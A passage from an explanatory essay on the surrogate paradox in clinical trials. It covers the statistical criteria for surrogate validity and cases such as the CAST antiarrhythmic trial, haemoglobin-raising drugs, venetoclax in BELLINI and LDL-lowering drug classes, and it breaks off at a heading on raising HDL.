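- Control: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.23

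The predicted effect is −0.13, which is exactly right. The prediction will be correct whenever Prentice's criterion holds and the analyst knows the chance of a good outcome at each level of S that occurs in either arm. In that sense, Prentice's criterion is much better than the reversal makes it look.

But researchers seldom know those chances in a new trial. They use a surrogate there because they haven't measured Y, and often they can expect only the direction of the association to carry over from earlier studies, meaning that a higher S goes with a better Y. Suppose the chances at the three levels in the new setting are 0%, 10% and 20%, instead of 0%, 10% and 100%. A higher S still goes with a better Y, and the treatment still moves everyone to level 1. But now 10% of treated people do well, compared with 7% of controls, so the treatment is beneficial.

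Joffe is right that the data in the example contain the correct answer, and anyone with trustworthy figures for each level should use them. Someone who knows only the direction can be certain of the sign of the effect only if distributional monotonicity holds.

### Why a high R² across trials isn't a guarantee

The trial-level R² comes from fitting a line through the results of many trials:

effect on Y in trial i = intercept + slope × effect on S in trial i + error in trial i

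R² is then 1 minus the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the effects on Y. In practice, the analysis must also allow for sampling error within each trial. Unlike the other criteria, this one can expose a reversal, because it uses the measured effect on Y in each trial. VanderWeele's treatment would appear as a point at +0.3 on the surrogate and −0.13 on the outcome, and it would stand out if the other points lay on a rising line through zero.

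R² only measures how close the points are to the regression line. If effects on Y equal −0.2 plus half the effects on S, R² is 1, yet every treatment that raises S by less than 0.4 does harm. A downward-sloping line can also have an R² of 1. Readers therefore need to see the line as well as the R².

Real trial-level associations are often much weaker. *JAMA*'s *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* describes an analysis by Ritchie and colleagues of 24 randomised phase 2 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that block signals restraining the immune system. Patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours don't, but across trials the correlation between the effect on tumour response and the effect on survival was 0.57 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). Squaring these figures gives an R² of about 0.32 (range 0.05 to 0.79). Ritchie and colleagues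 suggested avoiding tumour response as the main endpoint of such trials.

A newer method, described in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026), compares the two effects within each trial before combining the trials. It expresses each effect as the chance that a random treated person does better than a random control, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means no effect. The three-level treatment scores 0.65 on the surrogate and 0.435 on the outcome. A valid surrogate should have a gap near zero, so this gap of more than 0.2 would count strongly against the surrogate.

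Hughes and colleagues also argue for reporting prediction intervals, which give the likely range of results in a new, similar trial. A 95% confidence interval around the average gap is about

average ± t × s

where s is the standard error of the average and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of trials. A prediction interval is wider:

average ± t × √(s² + τ²)

Here τ measures how much the true gap varies from trial to trial. More trials reduce s but not τ. Suppose ten trials give an average gap of zero, with s = 0.02 and τ = 0.10. The confidence interval looks excellent, running from about −0.05 to 0.05, but the prediction interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.23. If a new treatment scores 0.60 on the surrogate, its score on the outcome could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.83, so the treatment might well be harmful.

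Even a prediction interval applies only to new trials that resemble the earlier ones. If every earlier drug raised S in nearly everybody, we can't use the line fitted to those trials to predict what happens with a drug that raises S in some people and lowers it in others. Trial-level methods commonly assume that the relation found in earlier trials holds in the new one, and *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) aims to relax that assumption.

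### Conditions that do exclude a reversal

Chen and colleagues found conditions that make a surrogate consistent with respect to averages, and Ju and Geng did the same for whole distributions. Both assumed that the treatment has no direct effect. VanderWeele's Proposition 3 is more general and allows a direct effect, as long as it is never harmful on average in any subgroup. Write W for everything that affects both S and Y, whether or not anyone has measured it. The proposition requires two things:

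- At every value of W, the average outcome E(Y | A, S, W) does not fall when S rises, or when A goes from 0 to 1 with S held fixed.
- At every value of W, the treatment does not lower the chance of exceeding any level of S. This is distributional monotonicity.

At each value of W, neither the shift in S nor the direct effect can lower the average outcome. Randomisation gives both arms the same mix of W, so the treatment can't lower the average outcome in the whole trial either. The earlier reversals all violate at least one of the two conditions.

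Researchers can't confirm VanderWeele's conditions, because W includes causes that nobody has measured. But they can sometimes refute distributional monotonicity, even in a trial that measured only S. If the treatment lowers the share of all patients above some level of S, it must do so in at least one subgroup. In the three-level example, a chart of S in the two arms would have shown the danger.

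Ju and Geng also showed that with many standard models, including generalized linear models and the Cox model for survival times, the sign of the effect on S determines the sign of the effect on Y despite unmeasured confounding. But in their usual form, without interactions, these models assume that the treatment changes S in the same direction in everyone and that S changes Y in the same direction in everyone, which is most of what we wanted to know.

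### Conditions that researchers can observe

Wu, He and Geng (2011), in *Sufficient conditions for concluding surrogacy based on observed data*, avoided unmeasured causes altogether. Let f(s, a) be the average outcome among people with surrogate level s in arm a. Their conditions, as Ma and colleagues restate them, are that f rises with s in at least one arm, and that f(s, 1) is at least f(s, 0) at every level. If the treatment also raises the share of patients above every level of S, it can't worsen the average outcome. When f rises in the control arm, the argument is

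E(Y1) = Σ f(s, 1) P(S = s | A = 1)
≥ Σ f(s, 0) P(S = s | A = 1)
≥ Σ f(s, 0) P(S = s | A = 0) = E(Y0)

The sums run over the levels of S. The first inequality holds because treated people do at least as well as controls at each level, and the second because the treatment shifts people towards higher levels, where outcomes are better. The argument does not require S to cause Y. Confounding may account for the whole association, since f describes patients who have a given S, not what would happen if S changed.

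Researchers can use data from a trial that measured S and Y to test whether the treatment shifts the whole distribution of S upwards, whether the average outcome rises with S, and whether any effect that remains at a given S is harmless. The *SurrogateParadoxTest* package on R-universe includes tests for all three.

A trial that measured Y doesn't need these conditions, because it shows directly whether the treatment helped. Hsiao and colleagues point out that a new trial without Y can check only the shift in S, and they write that the conditions would rule out the paradox there only if f stayed exactly the same between studies. That is slightly too strong, since the proof uses only inequalities. Outcomes at each level of S could be quite different in the new trial, provided that higher levels still meant better outcomes and treated patients still did at least as well as controls at each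 level. But checking this would still require measuring Y.

The conditions can also fail when a treatment does no harm. In the CD4 trial, treated women have about 13 fewer uninfected babies per hundred than untreated women with the same count. This is because the treated women at a given count have higher viral loads, not because the treatment hurts any babies. A failed test therefore means that the surrogate gives no guarantee, not that the drug is dangerous.

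### How strong must the surrogate's effect be?

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* takes another route, for the case where S and Y are both yes-or-no and the treatment has no direct effect. Let θ be the average effect of S on Y, meaning the change in the share of good outcomes if everyone's S went from 0 to 1. Knowing that θ is positive never excludes a reversal, whatever else the data show. But a large enough θ does. It must exceed the smaller of these two quantities:

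- 2 × P(Y = 1, S = 1 | A = 0) + P(Y = 0, S = 0 | A = 0)
- P(S = 0 | A = 1) + P(Y = 1, S = 1 | A = 0)

The control-arm figures can come from an earlier study that measured the outcome. The new trial only has to measure the share of treated people whose surrogate is still 0.

Suppose 20% of controls have both a good surrogate and a good outcome, 50% have neither, and 20% of treated people have a bad surrogate. The two quantities are 2 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.9 and 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the threshold is 0.4.

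To see where the 0.4 comes from, let p₁ be the share of people who would do well if everyone had S = 1, and p₀ the share if everyone had S = 0. Then θ = p₁ − p₀. With treatment, at least p₁ − 0.2 of people do well, because only the 20% whose surrogate is still 0 can miss the outcome they would have had at S = 1. Without treatment, at most p₀ + 0.2 do well: those with S = 0 are already part of p₀, and those with S = 1 make up the other 0.2. The treatment's effect is therefore at least

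(p₁ − 0.2) − (p₀ + 0.2) = θ − 0.4

If θ is 0.5, the treatment must produce at least ten more good outcomes per hundred people. If θ is 0.3, it could produce up to ten fewer. It may still be beneficial in that case, but we can't tell from these data.

Yin and colleagues call their criterion optimal because no other test using the same data could rule out a reversal in more cases. Whenever θ is below the threshold, some population would produce identical data and still have a reversal. They illustrate this with two populations that have the same control-arm results and the same surrogate results under treatment. In both, θ is 0.20 and the threshold is 0.60, but the treatment adds 14 good outcomes per hundred in one population and removes 10 in the other. In Chen and colleagues' heart drug example, θ is 0.301 and the threshold is 0.372, so the criterion correctly gives no guarantee.

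The criterion is very hard to pass in practice. Yin and colleagues applied it to ACCORD, a trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment in people with type 2 diabetes, with normal blood pressure as the surrogate and ten-year survival as the outcome. A θ above 0.688 would have excluded a reversal. Their estimate of θ, based on the share of deaths worldwide caused by high blood pressure, was 0.0135, about one-fiftieth of that. The treatment's effect on survival could have been anything from a loss of 33 percentage points to a gain of 16.5.

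Those limits are of little use for judging blood-pressure drugs, since nobody expects an effect of either size. They mostly reflect how common survival is. The reported figures imply that about 60% of the patients on standard treatment had normal blood pressure and survived, and this share enters the threshold directly. So the criterion is nearly useless when the goal is to prevent a rare bad outcome, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a surrogate.

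If the treatment may have a direct effect, the requirement becomes stricter. The effect of S on Y among treated people must then exceed

P(Y = 1 | A = 0) + P(S = 0 | A = 1)

In the worked example, the threshold is between 0.4 and 0.7, depending on how many controls do well despite a bad surrogate. In ACCORD it is 0.927. The threshold can be calculated from data in either version, but θ must come from outside knowledge or from an experiment that changes only S. A trial that measures only the surrogate cannot show that there is no direct effect.

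### Protecting individuals as well as averages

A surrogate that gets the sign of the average right can still lead to the individual surrogate paradox, in which the treatment harms a larger share of people than c₁ + c₂. Ma and colleagues found that almost none of the usual criteria rule this out. Prentice's criterion holds exactly in their example where the average improves and the treatment harms 23.5% of people, because half of those with a bad surrogate and three-quarters of those with a good one do well in each arm. They built another example, also with 23.5% harmed, that satisfies principal surrogacy. The conditions of VanderWeele and of Wu and colleagues don't rule out the individual paradox either, because they concern averages.

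The one exception is a yes-or-no surrogate with no direct effect, because the treatment can then harm a person only by changing their S. Either it lowers S, which happens to at most c₁ of people, or it raises S in someone whom a higher S harms, which describes at most c₂ of people. The treatment therefore harms at most c₁ + c₂ of people.

This protection is limited, because Chen and colleagues' heart drug also has a yes-or-no surrogate and no direct effect, yet it still lowers average survival. The drug avoids the individual paradox only because it worsens heart rhythm in a fair number of patients, which makes c₁ large.

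With three levels, even this protection disappears. The limit c₂ applies to each pair of levels separately, so the step from 0 to 1 could harm one tenth of people and the step from 1 to 2 a different tenth. A treatment that moved each group up its own harmful step would harm a fifth of people, even though moving everyone from any one level to a higher one would harm no more than a tenth.

A trial that measured Y can at least put limits on the share of people the treatment harms. That share is at least the rise in bad outcomes under treatment, and at most the share of controls who do well or the share of treated people who do badly, whichever is smaller. In the three-level example, 23% of controls and 10% of treated people do well, so the treatment harms between 13% and 23% of people.

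For a yes-or-no surrogate and outcome, Ma and colleagues found that knowing c₂ doesn't narrow the range. c₂ compares a person's outcomes at two levels of S under the same treatment, but harm from the treatment depends on how a person's outcome with it relates to their outcome without it. The upper limit can be lowered by assuming that few people's outcomes change when their surrogate doesn't, but no trial can check that assumption for each person.

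## When has this happened to patients?

The standard example comes from cardiology. Heart attack survivors often have premature beats, extra contractions that start in the heart's lower chambers. By the 1980s several studies had found that survivors with frequent premature beats were more likely to die. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) notes that this was true regardless of how well the heart pumped, so the beats seemed to be more than a sign of a badly damaged heart. Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very effectively, and many doctors expected this to prevent sudden deaths.

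The FDA had approved the drugs for life-threatening rhythm disorders and for milder ones that caused symptoms. Doctors also used them widely for benign premature beats. According to Maloney, advertisements in medical journals played down the risk that the drugs could themselves disturb the heart's rhythm. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other in April 1989.

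There had been at least one warning, a 1980 trial of the related drug lorcainide in which nine of 49 treated patients died, compared with one in the placebo group. The investigators attributed this difference to chance, and the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons. The results were not published until 1993, as *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts.

### The trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing premature beats saved lives. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first took the study drugs openly. Only those whose premature beats fell by at least 80%, and whose short runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90%, went on to the randomised stage. According to the trial's *Preliminary report*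 (1989), 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients qualified. The researchers then randomly assigned them to placebo or to whichever drug had suppressed their premature beats (encainide, flecainide or moricizine).

In April 1989 the board monitoring the trial's safety found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped both drugs. The final count, after an average of ten months, was slightly higher:

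| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3% of treated patients died, compared with 3.5% of the others. That is roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated, even though their surrogate had improved greatly. Fleming told the Institute of Medicine forum that the drugs tripled the death rate, but the ratio for all deaths is closer to 2.4.

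### Why did they die?

The investigators wrote in 1991 that the mechanism was unknown. Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues proposed the leading explanation in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment* (1995). Ischaemia is a shortage of blood reaching the heart muscle. Greenberg and colleagues counted each patient's first ischaemic event, which could be angina, a non-fatal heart attack, or a cardiac death or arrest. The treated group had 131 events and the placebo group had 129, but 55 of the events in the treated group were deaths or arrests, compared with 17 in the placebo group. They concluded that the drugs may have made ischaemic episodes fatal that patients would otherwise have survived.

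As in the invented CD4 trial, equal totals don't prove that this happened, because the drugs could also have prevented some episodes of angina and killed a similar number of other people. A separate analysis of the trial found that the extra deaths were as likely to follow heart failure as ischaemia, which further complicates this explanation. It too attributed most of the extra deaths to additional rhythm disturbances, and it found no sign that the drugs protected anyone.

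A harmful direct effect has by far the best support of the three routes to the paradox. Randomisation makes it very likely that the drugs caused the deaths. The obvious explanation is that they made the heart more prone to fatal rhythms while suppressing premature beats, the surrogate that doctors were counting. The harm involved the heart's rhythm in a broad sense but bypassed the surrogate.

Confounding probably explains why suppressing the beats brought no benefit to offset this harm. A scarred heart may produce both premature beats and sudden death, and suppressing the beats leaves the scar in place. Earlier studies adjusted for pumping strength, but that would have removed only part of the confounding. CAST can't establish whether this explanation is right, because the trial suppressed the beats only by giving patients the drugs.

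The remaining route, in which a treatment improves the surrogate in some people and worsens it in those who need it most, is hard to reconcile with the trial's design. Everyone who was randomised had already shown a large improvement on a study drug. Chen and colleagues' numerical example describes a heart-rhythm drug with no direct effect, but its reversal depends on the kind of patient the real trial had screened out.

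Researchers still dispute how far the result extends to other patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a 2025 review, points out that only 19% of CAST patients had had a blocked artery widened and another 19% had had bypass surgery, so many probably still had a poor blood supply to the heart. If Greenberg and colleagues are right, the drugs would be most dangerous for those patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning for heart attack survivors but argues that doctors have wrongly applied it to many other heart conditions that CAST didn't study.

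### Did the drugs kill 50,000 people?

The claim that "more than 50,000 persons died from taking antiarrhythmic drugs" over two years comes from *Deadly Medicine*, a 1995 book by the journalist Thomas Moore, as quoted in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997). No one could have counted these deaths individually, because a death caused by flecainide looks much like any other sudden death in a heart patient. They have to be estimated by applying an excess death rate from trials to the number of people taking the drugs.

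In CAST, the excess was 4.8 deaths per hundred patients over ten months. As a rough estimate, 200,000 people continuously exposed to that risk would have had about 11,600 excess deaths a year, or 23,000 over two years. Fleming and Powers put the number of users at over 250,000 a year, which would raise the two-year total to about 29,000. Both totals are probably too high for encainide and flecainide, since many users had never had a heart attack. For the total to reach 50,000, older antiarrhythmic drugs would have to have caused many of the deaths. That is possible, because they had most of the market, but Maloney noted in 1989 that no trial like CAST had tested their effect on survival.

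Anderson and colleagues looked for the extra deaths in national statistics. Coronary deaths per 100,000 Americans fell from 126 in 1985, before either drug was on sale, to 110 in 1988, when sales were near their peak, and to 103 in 1990, after sales had collapsed. They found no departure from a linear decline. They argue that an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have been easy to see.

This is decent evidence against the upper end of that range, but it is weaker than it sounds. An extra 6,000 deaths would have raised the rate by only about 2.5 per 100,000, roughly half of one year's normal decline. More importantly, Anderson and colleagues found that total prescriptions for this broad family of drugs were falling slightly before CAST, so the new drugs were replacing older ones. If the older drugs were about as dangerous, the switch would not have changed the national death rate, however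 many people the whole family was killing.

A death toll in the thousands is quite plausible, but 50,000 is a guess that rests on untested assumptions about who took which drugs. The toll has also grown in retelling. Moore compared deaths over two years with American combat losses in Korea or Vietnam, but Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* says the drugs killed more Americans *every year* than died in action in the whole Vietnam War.

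### Drugs that raise haemoglobin

Failing kidneys make too little of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, so patients become anaemic. Synthetic versions of the hormone correct the anaemia. Doctors monitor the treatment by measuring haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, or haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells.

In the 1990s, a randomised trial in patients with end-stage kidney disease compared a standard dose with a higher one meant to return haematocrit to normal. Fleming described the results to the Institute of Medicine forum. In both arms, every ten-point rise in haematocrit was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. The higher dose raised haematocrit by nearly ten points, which suggested it would cut deaths by at least 25%. Instead, the death rate was 30% higher. The estimate was imprecise, and taken alone, the increase could have been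 due to chance.

Two later trials in people with less advanced kidney disease make it unlikely that the harm was due to chance. In CHOIR, patients assigned to a high haemoglobin target had more deaths and serious cardiovascular events than those assigned to a lower one. TREAT compared a haemoglobin-raising drug with placebo in people who also had type 2 diabetes. The drug did not reduce deaths or cardiovascular events overall, but it increased strokes. TREAT was therefore a reversal for stroke, but for death and cardiovascular events taken together, the surrogate improved and the outcome didn't.

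Fleming attributes the deaths in the earlier trial to effects of the drug outside its intended target, probably including blood clots. These would be direct effects. Confounding seems very likely to explain the predicted benefit. Healthier patients respond better to the hormone, so they end up with more red cells, and they also live longer. Fleming and Powers rank haematocrit in kidney failure as a mere correlate of outcomes, their lowest category.

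Raising haematocrit may also be harmful in itself, because blood with more red cells is thicker, which could encourage clotting. If so, the paradox would come from confounding rather than from harm that bypasses the surrogate. These trials changed the dose and the blood count together, so they can't separate the two explanations. The evidence that aggressive treatment does harm is much stronger than the evidence for any particular mechanism.

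### Two cancer cases

Cancer trials often use progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival. Although it counts deaths, it can improve while more people die if progression is much more common than death. Suppose that in a group of 100 untreated patients, 55 get worse and another five die before getting worse. If a drug cuts the number who get worse to 30 but doubles the number who die first to ten, progression-free survival looks much better, with 40 events instead of 60.

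Something like this happened in BELLINI, a trial in multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. Patients whose disease had returned or resisted earlier treatment received two standard drugs, plus either venetoclax or a placebo. Venetoclax blocks BCL-2, a protein that keeps some cancer cells alive. It clearly lengthened progression-free survival, but more patients died in the venetoclax group. The FDA halted enrolment in other myeloma trials of the drug while it investigated.

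Infections were prominent among the early deaths, which suggests a direct effect of venetoclax, since healthy immune cells also rely on BCL-2. The genetic results suggest that the balance between benefit and harm varied among patients. Some patients' myeloma cells carry t(11;14), a swap of material between chromosomes 11 and 14 that tends to make the cells depend on BCL-2. These patients seemed to benefit most from venetoclax, without the same excess of deaths, but there were few of them in the trial.

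That pattern resembles the route in which a treatment helps the surrogate in the wrong people, but a direct effect could also explain it. The benefit could outweigh the toxicity in patients whose cancer responds strongly, while the same toxicity causes a net increase in deaths among the rest. A direct effect is the better-supported explanation, but the support is weaker than in CAST because the trial wasn't designed to establish what caused the deaths.

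PI3K inhibitors, which block an enzyme that helps cancerous blood cells grow and survive, are a less clear-cut case. Several were approved based on tumour responses or progression-free survival, and in 2022 the FDA reviewed the whole class. In randomised trials the drugs delayed progression, but in several of those trials the survival estimates suggested harm. The drugs can cause serious infections and inflammation of the bowel and lungs, which could plausibly shorten survival independently of their effect on the cancer.

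People with slow-growing blood cancers often live for many years, so most of the trials had recorded few deaths when the FDA looked at them. For several of the drugs, the results were compatible with either a modest increase in deaths or no increase. The similar pattern across related drugs is more worrying than any one estimate, but it doesn't establish a reversal for each drug. The FDA's outside advisers voted that future approvals in the class should be based on randomised trials. In later guidance, the FDA asks companies running randomised cancer trials to examine overall survival for signs of harm, even when it isn't the main endpoint.

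### When the surrogate moves and the outcome doesn't

Many well-known failures are not reversals. Fleming and Powers describe reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots during a heart attack. An hour after treatment, it had restored normal blood flow in 51% of patients, against 37% with the older drug alteplase. In a trial of 15,000 patients, 7.43% of those on reteplase died within 30 days, against 7.22% of those on alteplase. The death rate was slightly higher with reteplase, but even a trial of that size split evenly between the two drugs would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way. The fair reading is that better blood flow at one hour did not bring a detectable improvement in survival. Alteplase had been ahead at 30 minutes, so the researchers may have measured blood flow too late.

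Moricizine, the third drug in CAST, is a less clear case. The trial continued with it after dropping the other two. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who didn't take it, which looks like a reversal. Over the longer phase, there were 49 deaths and arrests from disturbed rhythm with moricizine and 42 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

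A reversal can also arise between two treatments that both work. In a Swedish trial that Fleming and Powers discuss, one whooping cough vaccine reduced cases by 85% and another by only 58%, yet the weaker vaccine produced higher levels of two leading antibodies. The stronger vaccine probably did better because it contained extra components that protected children through immune responses the two antibody tests didn't measure. This is the direct-effect route again, but here the direct effect is a benefit of the stronger vaccine. Anyone choosing between the vaccines by those antibody levels would have picked the less effective one.

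### Is a strong opposing direct effect unlikely?

Pearl remarked that a direct effect strong enough to overturn a surrogate's benefit is unlikely in practice. But VanderWeele reads the antiarrhythmic case as an example of such an effect, and the CAST results support his reading. One case can't refute a claim about what usually happens, but the medical examples suggest two reasons why the direct effect often doesn't need to be as strong as Pearl's remark implies.

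The surrogate's apparent benefit may be largely due to confounding. In the haematocrit trial, deaths were expected to fall by 25% but rose by 30%. If the expected benefit was real, a direct effect must have multiplied the death rate by about 1.7 (1.3 divided by 0.75). If the benefit was entirely due to confounding, a factor of 1.3 is enough. Confounding and a direct effect can therefore raise deaths together even when neither would do so alone.

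The other reason is that the possible benefit may be small. Only about two in every hundred CAST patients on placebo died of a disturbed heart rhythm. A drug that prevented all of those deaths would have saved about two people in a hundred, so a side effect that killed three in a hundred would have outweighed it. Doctors often give preventive drugs to people who would mostly be fine without them, and for these people even a fairly rare toxicity can be "strong" enough to outweigh the benefit.

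Pearl's remark is more convincing when a disease kills most patients quickly and the surrogate lies close to death on the causal path. Side effects then have to outweigh a large benefit before the treatment reduces survival overall. This can still happen, as it did in BELLINI, where patients had a serious cancer and progression-free survival was a fairly close surrogate.

### How common are reversals?

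There is no reliable estimate of how often the surrogate paradox occurs. To get one, researchers would need to know how every treatment that improved a surrogate affected the outcome. Usually they can't, because nobody has measured the outcome.

Instead, there are lists of failures. *A collection of misleading surrogate end points* (Svensson, 2009) contains 16, gathered by asking members of a mailing list that is critical of drug marketing. There were no formal criteria for inclusion, and the contributors chose to include only treatments with proven harms, partly because such cases were "more attention grabbing" and better for teaching. Because successes weren't eligible, the list can't show whether reversals happen once in every 20 treatments or once in every thousand.

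Some entries also don't meet the definition of the paradox. Doxazosin appears because it lowered blood pressure and led to more heart failure, but the trial compared it with another blood-pressure drug, not a placebo. Hormone therapy appears because it lowered cholesterol and increased stroke, dementia and breast cancer. Researchers don't use cholesterol to predict breast cancer, so the increase in breast cancer is a side effect, not a failure of the surrogate.

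Collecting every published trial with both measurements would be better, but those trials aren't a random sample either. Researchers are more likely to run a large outcome trial when a drug is widely used or already under suspicion, and unwelcome results may go unpublished, as those of the lorcainide trial did for 13 years. These biases can distort the published record in different directions, so it isn't clear whether reversals look too common or too rare.

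Chance also makes reversals hard to count. If a treatment has no effect on the outcome, about half of its trials will still show a worse outcome with treatment. Counting all of these results would greatly exaggerate the number of reversals, but counting only the statistically significant ones would miss most of the small reversals. CAST detected the harm from encainide and flecainide with fewer than 1,500 patients because the drugs more than doubled the death rate. A drug that raised the death rate by 5% could appear to have no effect even in a trial ten times as large.

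## Why does a surrogate hold for one drug class and fail for another?

Drugs that lower LDL cholesterol in one way have prevented heart attacks in trial after trial, while drugs that lower it in another way have mostly failed, and one of them killed people. The linear model shows how the same surrogate can have such different records:

total effect on Y = direct effect + slope × change in S

Drugs that act alike tend to have similar side effects, and so similar direct effects. They also tend to change S by changing the same thing in the body, so a one-unit change in S affects patients about equally whichever of the drugs they take. A drug from another class may have a different direct effect, a different slope or both. When it does, the surrogate has mechanism-specific validity. Yudkin, Lipska and Montori (2011), in *The idolatry of the surrogate*, say that surrogates mislead doctors for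 similar reasons, namely unwanted effects of the drug and an incomplete understanding of the disease.

### An example with two classes

Suppose S is a blood marker and two classes of drug raise it, one by acting on the liver and the other by acting on the gut. Each extra point of S produces one more good outcome per hundred patients. The liver drugs do nothing else, but the gut drugs also strain the heart, which costs six good outcomes per hundred. Researchers run three very large trials of each class:

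| Effect on S | Effect on Y, liver drugs | Effect on Y, gut drugs | Prediction from all six trials pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +2 | +2 | −4 | −1 |
| +4 | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| +6 | +6 | 0 | +3 |

Within each class the trials lie exactly on a line, so the trial-level R² is 1. A new gut drug that raised S by five points would produce one fewer good outcome per hundred, but someone who had seen only the liver trials would expect it to produce five more.

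Pooling the trials gives a line midway between the two classes, which predicts two more good outcomes from a drug that raises S by five points. That prediction is wrong for both classes. The pooled R² is only 0.23, so an analyst would probably reject S as a surrogate, even though S predicts the outcome perfectly within each class. If each gut drug raised S by four points more and had the same side effect, the pooled line would be almost flat, with an R² of 0.02.

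The result also depends on how many trials each class contributes. With 20 liver trials and one gut trial, the pooled R² could be high, and the gut trial would look like an outlier. An analyst who dropped it would discard the only evidence that the gut drugs are different.

In this example, the side effect is the same at every dose, so it shifts the whole line down. But many side effects grow with the dose. If the gut drugs' side effect prevented 1.5 good outcomes for every point they raised S, their line would pass through zero and slope downwards, and the drugs that improved S most would do the most harm.

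### Bowel cancer drugs

Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships*, looked for differences of this kind in advanced bowel cancer. An earlier analysis of chemotherapy trials had found that effects on progression-free survival predicted effects on overall survival well. A later one, which also included newer targeted drugs, found a weaker relation. Papanikos and colleagues took 35 trials and gave each of three classes its own intercept and slope:

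| Class | Trials | Slope (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemotherapy | 15 | 0.32 (0.09 to 0.55) |
| Drugs that block the growth of blood vessels | 11 | 0.48 (0.17 to 0.80) |
| Drugs that block EGFR, a growth receptor | 9 | 0.13 (−0.54 to 1.03) |

The slopes relate the logarithms of hazard ratios. With a slope of 0.32, a drug that halved the rate of progression or death would reduce the death rate by about 20%.

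Papanikos and colleagues conclude that the relation is weak for the EGFR drugs. But the interval for that class's slope includes the slopes of both other classes, so nine trials were too few to tell whether the EGFR drugs differ.

To remedy this, they propose a model that borrows information across classes, which pulls each slope towards the average. This raises the EGFR slope to 0.27, though its interval still includes zero. They also tested whether effects on tumour shrinkage predict effects on progression-free survival. In the EGFR class, tumour shrinkage failed as a surrogate when the class was analysed alone but passed when the model borrowed information from the other classes. Whether a surrogate passes in a small class can therefore depend on how similar the analyst assumes the classes to be.

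### Lowering LDL through its receptor

LDL particles carry cholesterol in the blood, and some of them lodge in artery walls. Liver cells remove the particles from the blood using receptors on the cell surface. Statins block an enzyme that the liver needs to make cholesterol, and the cells respond by producing more receptors. Ezetimibe stops the gut from absorbing cholesterol, and the liver responds in the same way. The protein PCSK9 destroys the receptors, so drugs that inhibit it leave more receptors in place.

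In 2016 Michael Silverman and colleagues compared nine ways of lowering LDL cholesterol. They combined 49 trials with 312,175 participants and 39,645 major vascular events, such as heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths (Newswise, *Study compares CV risk reduction of statin vs nonstatin therapies*). Healio's *Statins, nonstatin LDL-lowering therapies associated with similar CV benefit* (2016) reports that each reduction of 1 mmol/L (about 39 mg/dL) in LDL cholesterol was associated with a 23% lower risk of these events for statins (risk ratio 0.77). The risk was 25% lower (risk ratio 0.75) for four other treatments that act mainly through the LDL receptor: diet, ezetimibe, drugs that bind bile acids, and an operation that bypasses part of the bowel.

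This is good evidence that the benefit comes from the fall in LDL. A diet, a pill and an operation have few side effects in common, so if they had large effects on risk that didn't come through LDL, their results would probably have fallen off the statins' line. But the interval for the four other treatments runs from 0.66 to 0.86, so moderate differences could have gone unnoticed.

Silverman and colleagues then calculated what the fall in LDL should have achieved in trials of other drugs. Because risk ratios multiply, dividing the observed ratio by the expected one gives the part of the effect that the fall in LDL doesn't explain:

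| Treatment | Expected risk ratio | Observed risk ratio (95% interval) | Observed ÷ expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Niacin | 0.91 | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.99) | 1.03 |
| Fibrates | 0.94 | 0.88 (0.83 to 0.92) | 0.94 |
| CETP inhibitors | 0.90 | 1.01 (0.94 to 1.09) | 1.12 |
| PCSK9 inhibitors | 0.61 | 0.49 (0.34 to 0.71) | 0.80 |

Niacin, a vitamin that changes several blood fats at high doses, did about as well as its effect on LDL would suggest. Fibrates did somewhat better than their effect on LDL would suggest, perhaps because they mainly lower other harmful fats. The figures for PCSK9 inhibitors came from early trials, before the large trials designed to count heart attacks and strokes had finished. One of those large trials, *FOURIER*, later found that the PCSK9 inhibitor evolocumab reduced the trial's main outcome by 15% after 2.2 years, according to *Reasons Why Combination Therapy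 Should Be the New Standard of Care*. Only the CETP inhibitors clearly did worse than expected.

In 2012, Fleming and Powers cited a pill combining ezetimibe with a statin as an example of the dangers of approving drugs on surrogates, because data from three trials suggested more cancer deaths. In the later IMPROVE-IT trial, ezetimibe reduced cardiovascular events in proportion to the fall in LDL, without important side effects.

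The benefit of a given reduction in LDL can also depend on the patients. *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention* combined 17 trials of statins and other drugs. A reduction of 1 mmol/L in LDL cut events by 36% in populations where 1% of the placebo group had an event each year, but by only 13% where 3% did.

### Raising HDL

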